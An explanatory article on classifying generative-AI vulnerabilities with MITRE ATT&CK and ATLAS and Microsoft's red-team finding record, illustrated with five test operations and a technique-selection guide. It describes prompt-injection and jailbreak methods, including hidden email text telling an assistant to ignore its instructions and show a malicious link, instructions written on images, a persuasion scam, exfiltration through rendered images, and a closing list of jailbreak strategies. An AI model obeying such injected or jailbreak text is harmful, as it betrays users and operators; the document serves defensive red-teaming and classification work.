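# Classifying vulnerabilities in generative AI systems by tactic, technique, weakness and impact

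## What these frameworks classify and where they come from

A generative AI system is a product built around a model that produces text, images, audio, video or code, along with the data the model draws on and the software tools it can call. When such a system fails, it can do harm, for example by leaking a customer's records or explaining how to commit a crime. Security teams look for these failures by red teaming, or testing a system by acting as its attackers or users would. They write up each failure as a finding and use shared classification schemes so that other people can compare the findings and act on them. Several of the main schemes come from Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government.

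A list of test prompts and the bad answers they produced is of little use to the people who have to repair the system, because a bad answer can have any of several causes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in AI systems, separates three cases that all look like "wrong output". In the first, the court case *Mata v. Avianca*, a model invented legal citations and there was no step to check them. In the second, a model gives outdated regulatory information because the index it searches is out of date. In the third, the model's supplier updates it and the answers change without notice. Refreshing the index would fix only the second problem.

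*FailureAtlas* (2026) makes the same point about the servers that run language models. A "too many requests" error can come from clients that all retry at once, or from a server that never frees the slots it has reserved. Spacing out the retries fixes only the first problem. Both works deal mostly with accidental faults. For a deliberate attack, a list of outputs also omits who could have done it, how their text reached the model, and what they stood to gain.

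### Six terms and a burglary

When a burglar breaks into a house, the tactic is his aim of getting in. The technique is forcing a window, a method many other burglars use. The procedure is what he did at this particular house, which was to slide a screwdriver under the kitchen sash at two in the morning and lever until the catch gave way. The weakness is the catch, which was held by two short screws, and the impact is the loss of the jewellery upstairs. The burglar is the actor, a term that in AI testing also covers people with no hostile intent, such as a customer who stumbles on a fault. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the tactic as the "why", the technique as the "how", and the procedure as the specific implementation.

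Different people need different parts of this record. The householder needs the weakness, since longer screws will also hold against the next burglar, whatever he comes for. The neighbours need the technique, and a locksmith checking the repair needs the procedure so he can repeat it. The impact affects how much anyone should spend, because the same bad catch hardly matters on an empty shed.

Separating tactic from technique also distinguishes between identical actions done for different purposes. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) gives the example of an intruder who deletes files. Deleting them to hide traces falls under the tactic of evading defences, while deleting them to destroy the data falls under a tactic that MITRE calls Impact.

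The term "impact" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. MITRE added Impact as a tactic in 2019 for attacks that damage, block or falsify information. Data theft falls under Collection and Exfiltration instead. In a finding, "impact" means any resulting harm, including data theft.

### The parts of a generative system that someone can attack

A model can be compromised before the operator installs it. MITRE (2023) describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration whose makers altered a language model so that it returned false facts, then uploaded it to the largest public model hub. Anyone who downloaded it risked spreading the misinformation.

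The model also receives text from several sources. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, such as the assistant's role and the topics it must refuse. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can change the text the model receives. Some systems also keep a memory of earlier conversations, and a false entry in that memory can distort later sessions.

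Tools let the model take actions such as searching the web, sending an email or running code. An agent is a generative system that calls tools and takes actions over several steps. Tools bring in untrusted text and give an attacker a way to get data out. In another of MITRE's cases, an attacker could feed a malicious website to ChatGPT through a plugin, take control of the chat session and extract the conversation history.

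The output display is easy to overlook, but if it turns text into clickable links, the model's output can lead a user to an attacker's site. The system also runs on ordinary software, which holds secrets such as API keys. MathGPT, an app that used the model GPT-3 to answer maths questions, was vulnerable to prompt injection (defined below) that gave access to the host machine's environment variables and the app's GPT-3 API key. An attacker with that key could have run up charges on the app's account.

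Drawing on Microsoft's own test operations, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that attacks on a bare model may not work on the finished product. They add that testers who ignore the product's input filters, databases and cloud resources will probably miss important flaws.

### Prompt injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that it does something its operator or user did not intend. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, an email or a web page. Bullwinkel and colleagues imagine an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text instructing the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show a malicious link, which the user may click. The attack works because language models often struggle to tell the operator's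 instructions from material they should only read.

A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine cites the "grandma" attack, in which someone uses a grandmother persona to coax a chatbot into giving harmful answers or writing malicious code.

In the email case, the assistant gives an outsider's text authority it should not have. The user is the victim, and the link need not break any content rule. In the grandma case, the user is the attacker and types the request openly, and the model's training to refuse fails. One attack can involve both failures, for instance when hidden text in a document makes a model write something it would normally refuse to write. The two failures need different repairs, because teaching a model to refuse more kinds of criminal requests would do little for an assistant that treats incoming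 email as instructions.

People in the field apply this distinction loosely. The Infosecurity Magazine article classifies the grandma attack as prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one operation as jailbreaking a model that reads images, but label its technique prompt injection because the testers wrote the malicious instructions onto the picture. Anyone judging someone else's test should therefore read the procedure before relying on the label.

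Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts database commands into a field meant for data. SQL injection exploits a rigid flaw of syntax, and programmers have a definite remedy in parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. One commentator in Infosecurity Magazine argues that prompt injection exploits the model's intended function of acting on plain language, so a complete fix is unlikely and testers can offer only statistical assurance. An observation from Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models is consistent with this view. The larger models were generally better at following user instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same ability may make a model easier to jailbreak.

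### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

The vocabulary is older than today's language models. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX inside a working part of its corporate network. One team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them, and both teams needed the same names for what the attackers did. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, grew out of those exercises. Strom and colleagues date the first version to September 2013 and the public release to May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The original covered Windows networks, and MITRE later added other operating systems, phones, cloud services and industrial controls. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part for company networks reached 15 tactics and 227 techniques in October 2026, including new entries about AI.

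Machine learning had no comparable reference when Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) to provide one. They counted more than 200 papers from the previous two years on adversarial attacks alone, far more than engineers or lawyers could follow. Their list has 11 intentional failures and 6 unintentional ones. They judged that in 7 of the 11 intentional failures, the attacker does not violate the traditional notion of access or authorisation. For example, someone who copies a model by querying it many times sends the same kind of traffic as a paying customer, so a security team that watches only for break-ins could easily miss the attack.

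The unintentional failures include reward hacking, in which a system that learns from rewards acts in unintended ways because the stated reward differs from the true one. So the idea that a vulnerability scheme should also cover failures without an attacker was already present in 2019. However, the 2019 list did not divide attacks into stages. It named model stealing, for example, but had no place to record what the attacker did before or afterwards.

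The attack stages come from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations. *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (Microsoft, 2020) explains that the matrix follows ATT&CK's structure so that security analysts need not learn a new framework. The more substantive reason it gives is that attackers combined ordinary methods such as phishing with methods specific to machine learning, and stole models as a step towards evading them. A record of such an attack therefore has to list both kinds of technique in order.

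The matrix became ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, with version 2.0 in spring 2021. A MITRE manager quoted in Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* wanted a stronger name to encourage adoption. When the website opened that June, ATLAS had 30 techniques and 16 tactics, 14 of which came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021).

MITRE added language models in a November 2023 update, whose case studies included PoisonGPT, MathGPT and the ChatGPT plugin leak. In autumn 2025, it worked with the security company Zenity to add techniques for attacking agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory and sending data out through its tools. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists a total of 15 tactics and 66 techniques. The number of techniques had more than doubled in four years, while the number of tactics had barely changed. This fits Strom and colleagues' view that attackers'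 goals seldom change.

In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that the latest phase of one contributing project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. They also report a move to monthly releases. A finding with an ATLAS label should therefore include the version number, or a later reader may not know which labels were available to the tester.

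### Four kinds of framework

ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogue how attackers achieve their aims. MITRE describes the two as complementary, and classifying an attack that starts with a phishing email and ends inside a model will require entries from both. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, is broadly similar.

To explain why an attack was possible, the tester needs a catalogue of weaknesses. Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK does not list every way to attack software, and they refer readers who need such a list to other MITRE efforts, including CWE, which catalogues types of weakness. In a burglary, forcing a window would belong in a catalogue of techniques, and a badly fastened catch would belong in a catalogue of weaknesses.

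Neither kind ranks its entries by importance. Ranked risk lists do, and the best known are the Top 10 lists from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. A team that has two weeks and doesn't know where to start can work from the top of the list. But the ranking reflects a whole industry, so it may be a poor guide to an unusual product.

Published overviews group these frameworks differently. The table in Infosecurity Magazine puts ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 together because both describe what can go wrong. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) sorts sources by whether they concern vulnerabilities, adversaries or incidents. The incident sources, which record what has already happened, fall outside the four kinds here. The largest, the AI Incident Database, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. Contributors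 may classify each incident by harm, intent and cause, but most reports contain only basic details such as the date and the organisation involved. These reports are useful as evidence that something went wrong, but much less useful for finding the weakness behind it.

The fourth kind is the severity score, which rates how serious a particular vulnerability is. The standard one is CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. *FailureAtlas* has no severity axis, on the ground that a fault's severity depends almost entirely on how hard it is to detect. That may hold for the servers behind a model, but it is doubtful for attacks on a whole product. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another. A leak of conversation history could expose someone's medical history in the second product, even if it were no harder to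 detect there than in the first.

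## Microsoft's scheme for describing a vulnerability, with five test operations

Catalogues of techniques and catalogues of weaknesses cover different parts of a finding, so a tester still has to put the parts together. Microsoft's AI red team does this with a single record. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) published the record's layout, along with five of the team's operations written up in it. The record has to work both for ways to steal data and for chatbots that leave an unhappy person feeling worse, because the team looks for both.

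Microsoft's scheme has five fields: system; actor; tactics, techniques and procedures; weakness; and impact. The system is the whole model or application under test, and the other terms have the same meanings as in the burglary example. The testers label tactics and techniques with terms from ATT&CK or ATLAS whenever one fits.

The team divides impacts into security and safety. Security impacts include stolen or altered data and leaked passwords. Safety impacts are mostly illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. The team defines these safety categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

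The fields need not match one to one. An attack may combine several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and cause several impacts, and one weakness may need more than one repair. The five published records have no field for repairs because the red team only identifies risks and the product's developers fix them. The red team's record therefore has to inform the developers, and a fair test of it is whether they could start work from it.

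### The email assistant, field by field

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The system is the assistant, and the actor is a scammer who emails the user. The technique is indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), and the procedure is to hide text in the email that instructs the assistant to include a malicious link. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. The impact depends on where the link leads, and could be stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

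The example does not include a tactic. "Initial access" would fit, because Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes indirect injection as the most reliable way to gain initial access in a year of tests on agents.

The example also lists only one weakness, and a tester could reasonably add others. The link is much more dangerous if the assistant's display makes it clickable, and the hidden text reaches the model only if nothing strips it from incoming mail. Developers could change either of these in an ordinary software release, but they have no comparable way to stop a language model from confusing instructions with data. A tester who records only the model's flaw therefore leaves out the weaknesses that are easier to fix.

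One real operation, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe briefly, shows how a single attack can produce several entries. The testers wrote prompt injections in a language rare in training data and used them to identify internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that ran those functions. When the script ran, it sent out private user data. At least two flaws seem to have helped, since the application revealed its internals and then ran code that an outsider had in effect dictated. Fixing either flaw might have stopped this attack, but a later attacker who already knew the function names would need only the second.

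### The operations behind the scheme

Microsoft says its team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 24% of the products were models on their own. The rest were built around a model. Apps and features made up 45% of all the products, plugins 16%, and copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, 15%.

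Most of the work tested products, but three of the five published operations test something close to a bare model: one that reads images, one that writes text and one that draws pictures. The other two, a chatbot and a video application, resemble those products. This affects which flaws the examples show, because a tester who has only a model to examine will tend to find the flaw in the model.

The team's generative AI operations go back to 2021, but the technology news site DIGIT, citing a Microsoft report, counts 67 operations in 2024 alone. If Microsoft counted operations the same way in both places, most of the work behind the scheme dates from that one year. In 2021 the team mainly tested ordinary application security, and it did more testing for harmful content after that.

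### Starting from the impact

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with impact, although it comes last in the record. The team first asks what harm could occur in the real world, then works backwards to how an attacker could cause it. They argue that an operation planned this way is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks than one planned around attack methods.

If the email assistant is going to a law firm, the worst impact is probably that a client's letters reach the other side in a lawsuit. Working backwards from that impact, a team could find three ways for the letters to leak: through a link that a lawyer clicks, through an email that the assistant sends by itself, or in a summary for a colleague who should never have had access to the case. The team would test the first two by hiding text in incoming messages, and the third by checking permissions, which involves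 no attack. A team that started from a list of jailbreaks might instead have spent its time on a less serious failure, such as getting the assistant to swear.

Knowing what a system can do and where people will use it helps narrow the choice of tests. Larger models can often read base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, so an attacker can use it to disguise a malicious instruction. A small model may be unable to decode the instruction, in which case the attack fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained" and think testing it with advanced encodings is probably a waste of resources. For the same reason, testers may not need to check a small model for dangerous advice about chemical or biological weapons if it has only basic knowledge of them.

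A model's limited capabilities can rule out some attacks from the test plan, but they do not determine how much harm an attack would do. That depends largely on where the system is used, as in the paper's comparison between creative writing and patient records. A less capable model in a hospital might need no tests with base64 but still need many for leaks.

A decision to skip a test applies only to the model the team examined. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) notes that applications now often combine several models with outside tools and data. If one of those models can decode base64, the others' inability to do so offers little protection. A test plan should therefore list the model's name and version beside each skipped test.

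When several attacks would have the same impact, the easiest is usually the one to try first. Researchers have developed attacks that use gradients computed inside a model to find the input most likely to produce a chosen output. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. In the red team's experience, simple methods often worked just as well and sometimes better. SC Media reports that real attackers stretched the logos of well-known brands to get past an AI system that detects phishing pages.

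Testers who start from the impact can only work backwards from harms they have thought of. After a year of tests on agents, Microsoft reported that the results had confirmed some of its earlier predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. In July 2026 the company announced a network of outside testers and gifts to 18 university labs. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says Microsoft did this because many of the most serious failures require knowledge of a subject, language or region that no single internal team can fully replicate. A sensible plan probably reserves some time for tests that begin with no particular harm in mind.

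### Five operations and what a developer could repair

The table lists the main entries for each operation in shortened form. Most of the techniques have an ATLAS or ATT&CK number in the original records.

| System | Actor | Techniques | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-processing application | Hostile user | Active scanning; exploiting a public-facing application; exploiting a flaw to gain privileges | CWE-918, server-side request forgery | Unauthorised gain in privileges |
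| Vision-language model | Hostile user | Access to the model's API; prompt injection | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
| State-of-the-art language model | Scammer | Access to the model's API; jailbreak | Insufficient safety training | A person falls for a scam |
| Chatbot | User in distress | Access to the model; extended conversation in the role of the user (no catalogue number) | Improper safety training | Possible harm to the user's mental health |
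| Text-to-image generator | Ordinary user | Access to the model | Model bias | Content that may reinforce gender stereotypes |

The flaw in the video application had the clearest fix, and the AI model played almost no part in the attack. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video, that allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. The testers scanned the services behind the application and prepared a malicious playlist file, which tells video software where to fetch the pieces of a video. They uploaded it and checked the replies for details of internal resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues judged that an attacker could have used the flaw to gain higher privileges in the system.

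This case is the clearest of the five in showing one weakness with two repairs. The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and isolated it from the network, which should limit the damage from any similar flaw found later.

CWE-918 is the catalogue number for server-side request forgery, so a security engineer who reads it knows what type of flaw to look for. But it does not identify FFmpeg, the outdated component. A developer who had only the weakness field might spend a day searching the application's own code for places where it fetches URLs. The written account of the case mentions the outdated component, which would have been useful as a second entry under weakness.

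The other four records are harder to act on. In the image case, the testers wrote malicious instructions on a picture and sent it to a model that takes images and text. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when the testers typed the request, but often complied when the instructions were on the picture. In the published example, according to SC Media, the model gave advice on committing identity theft.

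"Insufficient safety training" is a poor summary of this result. The comparison between typed and pictured requests is much more useful, because it suggests that the model's refusals had not carried over from text to images. A developer could add pictures with harmful instructions to the training data, or extract the text from each picture and run it through the same filter as typed requests. Neither repair follows from the weakness field. The case description also gives only "usually" and "often" instead of counts, so a developer could not use it to measure how much a repair had helped.

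For the scam operation, the testers examined whether a language model could persuade people to take risks. They wrote a prompt that described persuasion tactics and assured the model that nobody would be harmed. With that assurance, the model accepted the scam as its goal. The testers then connected it to text-to-speech and speech-to-text programs so that a victim could talk with it aloud. Bullwinkel and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. It shows that a scammer could build such a system, but not how many people would believe it.

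The system field in this record lists only the language model, although the harm comes from the larger system that the scammer built around it. The speech programs did what their makers intended. The model's developer could train it to give less weight to reassurances, and a company that hosts the model could look for accounts that use it to hold hundreds of similar conversations. Only the training repair fits the recorded weakness, which is again insufficient safety training. The weakness entries for the image case and the scam case are interchangeable, even though the first requires a change in how a model handles pictures and the second a change in how a model responds to a false promise.

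The chatbot case has no attacker. Testers played someone in distress, such as a person with depressive thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, in conversations of several turns. Microsoft used human testers because it believes only humans can fully assess the range of exchanges that users might have with such a system. The extended conversation is the technique without a catalogue number, which is unsurprising because ATT&CK and ATLAS list what attackers do, and a person who asks a chatbot for comfort is not attacking it.

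The recorded impact is a possible effect on the user's mental health. The record describes the conversations and the harm the testers feared, but it doesn't include a specific reply that a developer could correct, so it is useful as a test plan but limited as a finding.

Microsoft's later work suggests that "improper safety training" was also too narrow. The company has since adopted a Sensitive Interactions Policy for systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. According to Microsoft, the policy requires techniques that prevent humanlike behaviour and sets boundaries against emotional entanglement. Its protections for consumer products include system prompt changes, content filters, preset responses to talk of suicide and age limits. A developer could put most of these in place without retraining the model, but the 2025 record would have pointed to training alone.

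The text-to-image case has no attacker either. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. The repetition matters because a single picture of a woman as a secretary is unobjectionable, and the problem appears only if nearly every secretary is a woman and nearly every boss a man.

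Fifty pictures are enough to detect a strong tendency but not a slight one. A generator that drew men and women as bosses equally often would produce between 18 and 32 male bosses in about 97% of such tests. If 45 of the 50 bosses were men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If 29 were men, the result could be due to either chance or a slight tendency. Bullwinkel and colleagues show sample pictures instead of counts, so readers can see the pattern they had in mind but cannot judge its size.

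The record lists the weakness as "model bias", which does little more than restate the impact. A developer could rebalance the training pictures, or have the product vary the gender whenever a prompt leaves it open. Before choosing, the developer would need to know the right proportion of women, which the record doesn't specify. It could be half, or the real share of women among secretaries, and the developer would judge the same 50 pictures differently under the two standards.

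The entries for models are vague because researchers have a limited understanding of why a model answers certain prompts with harmful content, as SC Media notes in its summary of the paper, and because people disagree about what counts as harmful. The FFmpeg flaw is in a particular program that a developer can replace, but a tester who sends prompts to a model from outside can't identify a comparable part. "Insufficient safety training" is a guess about the cause, since the published procedures don't examine how the models were trained.

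Testers could avoid the guess by recording the narrowest fault they observed. For the image case, they could write "refuses typed requests for illegal content but complies when the request is in an image". The developer can start from that description, which doesn't depend on any assumption about training.

The actor field worked better. By entering "user in distress" or "ordinary user", the testers could record failures that a scheme for attacks alone would have excluded. But they had to describe these users in terms meant for attackers. Opening a chatbot, for example, became "access to the model", which may be accurate but doesn't help explain the harm.

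### What Microsoft has added since

Microsoft's resource page for its AI red team still listed the 2025 paper in 2026. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025 alone, which is more than the 80 or so that the original scheme was based on. Microsoft describes the 2025 total as a 1.5-fold increase on the year before.

Most of the additions affect one field of the record or what happens after a tester has filled in the record. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a separate list of failures for agents, and the company added seven categories to it in June 2026. The new version of Microsoft's internal AI rules also distinguishes between models, platform services (which developers use to build AI products) and applications. Those terms would make the system field more exact. In the scam case, for example, they would separate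 the model from the application the scammer built on it.

Microsoft also keeps a central catalogue of dozens of AI risks, which it has linked to its "Bug Bar", a set of categories and severity levels for AI flaws. The link lets the teams that assess, detect and respond to a problem use related labels, but it does not necessarily make the labels more precise. Microsoft's severity classification includes the category "inference manipulation", defined as changing a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. The hidden text in the email and the instructions on the picture both seem to fit this definition, although they need different repairs.

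Another addition concerns flaws that exist before anyone writes the code. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) traces the most expensive safety failures almost always to early design decisions that nobody questioned, such as giving an agent a tool without working out what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds such a problem, the product is mostly complete. The Clarity program asks developers about their plans at the start and saves their answers, including possible failures, with the code. None of the five published records lists a design decision as its weakness. In the email example, one candidate would be the decision to let the assistant display links from unknown senders.

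RAMPART, which Microsoft released at the same time, bears most directly on repair. Microsoft observed that lessons from its tests tended to stay in each operation's report, even though an attack on one product often works on another with small changes. RAMPART lets developers turn a finding into an automatic test that runs whenever they change the product. It builds on PyRIT, the red team's tool for automating attacks. Each test sends the attack to the agent and checks its behavior, including which tools it calls and what side effects follow. Developers write and run the tests themselves and treat a failure like any other bug.

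This makes the procedure field more valuable than it looks in the 2025 records. A developer who cannot say why a model follows instructions in an email can repeat the attack after every change and see whether it still works. They can also test whether a repair stops variants of the attack. But RAMPART's most mature tests are for indirect prompt injection, so it would help more with the email assistant than in the case of the distressed user, where a person has to judge the replies.

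A test with a language model can pass on one run and fail on the next, so RAMPART can repeat it many times and apply a threshold. Microsoft's example is an action that must be safe in at least 80% of runs. Whether that is good enough depends on the impact. Suppose the email assistant passes this test and resists a hidden instruction exactly 80% of the time, with each attempt independent of the others. A scammer who sends ten such emails then has about an 89% chance that at least one works.

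## Choosing techniques from MITRE ATLAS for each kind of generative system

A reader can use the ATLAS number in a finding to look up what the testers did. A team planning a test uses the same catalogue to decide what to try. The July 2026 release lists 178 techniques and sub-techniques. Many can't apply to a given product, and few teams have time to try all the rest.

### What the catalogue contains

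The whole catalogue is one data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). It holds tactics, techniques, sub-techniques, mitigations and case studies, each with its own number.

ATLAS has 16 tactics, of which 14 link to a matching tactic in ATT&CK and two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker reaches a model, from full knowledge of its internals to using a product that runs on it. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model, such as by training a copy to practise on. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, which makes it hard to counter.

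A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. Direct, indirect and triggered injection are the three sub-techniques of LLM (large language model) Prompt Injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions. In triggered injection, the instructions take effect when a user does something or an event occurs, such as a new email arriving. A tester needs different access for each sub-technique, so the sub-technique is a more useful label than the technique.

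MITRE gives each mitigation, or measure that defenders can take, a category (policy, AI or general security) and the stages of development where it applies. Some mitigations come with warnings that help testers choose attacks. For example, limits on the number of requests may do nothing against an attack that takes only a few requests, or one carried out on an offline copy of the model. If a developer relies on such limits, these are the attacks to try.

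Case studies describe particular attacks, including LLM jacking, in which criminals break into accounts used to pay for AI services and resell the access.

Every technique and sub-technique also has one or more platform tags. The Predictive AI tag covers models that classify or score things, such as a malware detector. Generative AI covers generative systems, Agentic AI covers agents, and Enterprise covers the ordinary computers, accounts and networks around a model. The entries in the July 2026 file fall into five groups.

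| Tags | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive, Generative and Agentic (11 also have Enterprise) | 60 | Training Data Poisoning |
| Generative and Agentic | 32 | LLM Jailbreak |
| Agentic only | 27 | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Enterprise only | 49 | Valid Accounts |
| Predictive only, or Predictive and Enterprise | 10 | Evade AI Model |

Most of the 60 entries with all three AI tags concern things any model has, such as training data and suppliers. Only 59 entries are specific to generative systems, and 27 of those apply only to agents.

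Each entry also has a maturity level, which MITRE introduced in September 2025 to record the evidence behind a technique. A Feasible technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A Demonstrated one has worked against a realistic system, for example in a red team exercise, and a Realized one has appeared in a real attack. The July 2026 file has 18 Feasible entries, 92 Demonstrated and 68 Realized. A high level doesn't mean the technique will work often or do much harm on the system under test.

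### Growth since September 2025

In September 2025, MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in ATLAS. By July 2026, there were 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. The combined number of techniques and sub-techniques had grown by 59%, from 112 to 178. Fourteen of the current entries have a creation date of 30 September 2025 but seem to be missing from the September total, so the number added after the September release may be closer to 50 than 66.

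The new tactic is Lateral Movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised system to others. MITRE points out that agents are valuable targets at this stage because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

Cunningham and Dotter credit Secure AI, a project that MITRE and its partner companies began in 2024, with more than 20 new case studies and more than 10 new mitigations. The September figures may already include some of these, so adding them to the earlier totals could count them twice.

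The largest group of new entries applies to agents. Of the 27 entries that apply only to agents, 26 were created on or after 30 September 2025. The exception, AI Agent Tool Invocation, dates from 2023. A team that reused a test plan from the summer of 2025 would therefore test almost nothing specific to agents.

However, a technique with a new number may describe an attack that is already known. PoisonGPT, an altered language model that its makers uploaded to a public hub, was already a case study in 2023. It would now fit under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models, an entry MITRE created on 31 July 2026.

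### Three filters and what each one drops

A tester can narrow the list of ATLAS techniques by platform, then by the system's parts, then by maturity, but each filter can remove an attack that matters.

For a chat model without tools, filtering by the Generative tag leaves 92 entries and removes the 49 that have only the Enterprise tag. One of the removed entries is Exploit Public-Facing Application, which Microsoft's testers used against the video application with the outdated FFmpeg. Another is Drive-by Compromise, even though it includes attacks on generative systems through instructions in a web page that the model reads.

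For an agent, filtering by the Agentic tag leaves 119 entries, including all 92 with the Generative tag. Adding the Enterprise tag brings the total to 169 of the 178. So a platform filter wide enough to avoid these losses removes only nine entries, and even those need checking. For example, MITRE gives only the Predictive tag to an entry on using a stolen session cookie to open someone's AI chat history or an agent's control panel. This is probably a mistake, because the companion entry on stealing the cookie has the Enterprise tag.

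In Black-Box Transfer, another of the nine, an attacker develops an attack on a similar model and then uses it on the target. This technique also has only the Predictive tag, although MITRE's entry on jailbreaks cites research on transferable attacks against language models.

The parts filter accounts for most of the exclusions. The tester has to apply it by hand because ATLAS has no tag for retrieval, memory or picture input. The law firm's email assistant, for example, might have incoming mail, a searchable store of case files, a tool for sending email, a display and a login. The tester reads each ATLAS entry's description and keeps the entry if the attack needs only these parts.

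The tester can drop some entries at this step because they describe what attackers do away from the system. For example, Consumer Hardware has the highest maturity level, but it only describes attackers acquiring computers, so the tester has nothing to try. Such entries still help the tester decide what equipment to assume the attacker has.

The parts filter can miss techniques if the list of parts is incomplete. In LLM Response Rendering, an attacker gets the model to include an image in its answer, with private data in the image's URL. The user's software fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server without a click. A team that thinks of the display only as the place where answers appear would probably miss this technique.

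Checking one part at a time can also miss attacks that need several parts. Some agents can't use certain tools while the current turn of a conversation contains untrusted text. MITRE describes attackers who write instructions for the agent to follow on a later turn, when that restriction no longer applies. A tester who tries incoming mail and the tool that sends mail separately, each in a fresh conversation, would miss this attack.

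If the plan kept only techniques whose maturity is Realized, it would no longer include the hidden text that tricked the email assistant. Maturity is the most tempting filter because it seems to separate real attacks from theoretical ones, and Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website now offers it to help users set priorities. Keeping only Realized entries reduces the 92 with the Generative tag to 34. Of the 32 that have only the Generative and Agentic tags, just four remain: LLM Prompt Injection, its direct version, LLM Jailbreak and LLM Prompt Crafting. Indirect injection and all the entries specific to retrieval are removed.

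Removing only the Feasible entries is milder and leaves 81 of the 92. Even so, the levels can be a poor guide to what attackers do:

- Extract LLM System Prompt is Feasible, but a sub-technique for discovering the system prompt, which is much the same attack, is Demonstrated.
- AI Agent Tool Invocation is Demonstrated, but stealing data and destroying data through tool invocation are both Realized, and an attacker can do neither without invoking a tool.
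- Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is Feasible, although MITRE cites reports of real cases, including one in which the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million.

Maturity is a safer guide to which techniques to try first than to which to leave out. A Feasible technique is worth trying early if its impact on this system would be severe.

### Starting points for five architectures

The table lists the main entries to consider for each kind of system. For an agent that uses retrieval, the entries for text models, retrieval and agents all apply.

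| Architecture | Entries to consider | What makes them possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text model behind an interface | Direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000); LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054); Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) | An attacker can type to the model |
| RAG | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070); False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071); RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | The model reads documents that other people wrote |
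| Agent | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053); triggered prompt injection (AML.T0051.002); memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000); Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | The model can act, and its memory and settings last |
| Open-weight model | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018); supply chain compromise of a model (AML.T0010.003) | Anyone can change the model's files and republish them |
| Image, audio or video model | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), if it reads media; Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034); Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) | Media can hide text, cost a lot to generate and imitate real people |

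### A text model behind an interface

An attacker can reach a model directly through its API or indirectly through a product built on it. MITRE notes that many products rely on the same models and so share their vulnerabilities. An attacker can find a jailbreak on the bare model and then try it on every product that uses that model. A tester can also start with the bare model, but has to repeat the attack on the product, whose filters may stop it.

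Direct injection and jailbreak overlap. MITRE's definition of direct injection includes misusing a model to produce harmful content, and a user who types such a request may also be attempting a jailbreak. The tester can use both labels if the request overrides both the operator's instructions and the model's safeguards.

"Jailbreak" is a very broad entry. MITRE lists nine common strategies for writing the prompts:

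- telling the model to ignore earlier instructions
- giving it a role to play
- placing the forbidden content in a story
- asking for an analysis or template that contains the content
- starting with harmless requests and escalating over several turns
- demanding a strict output format
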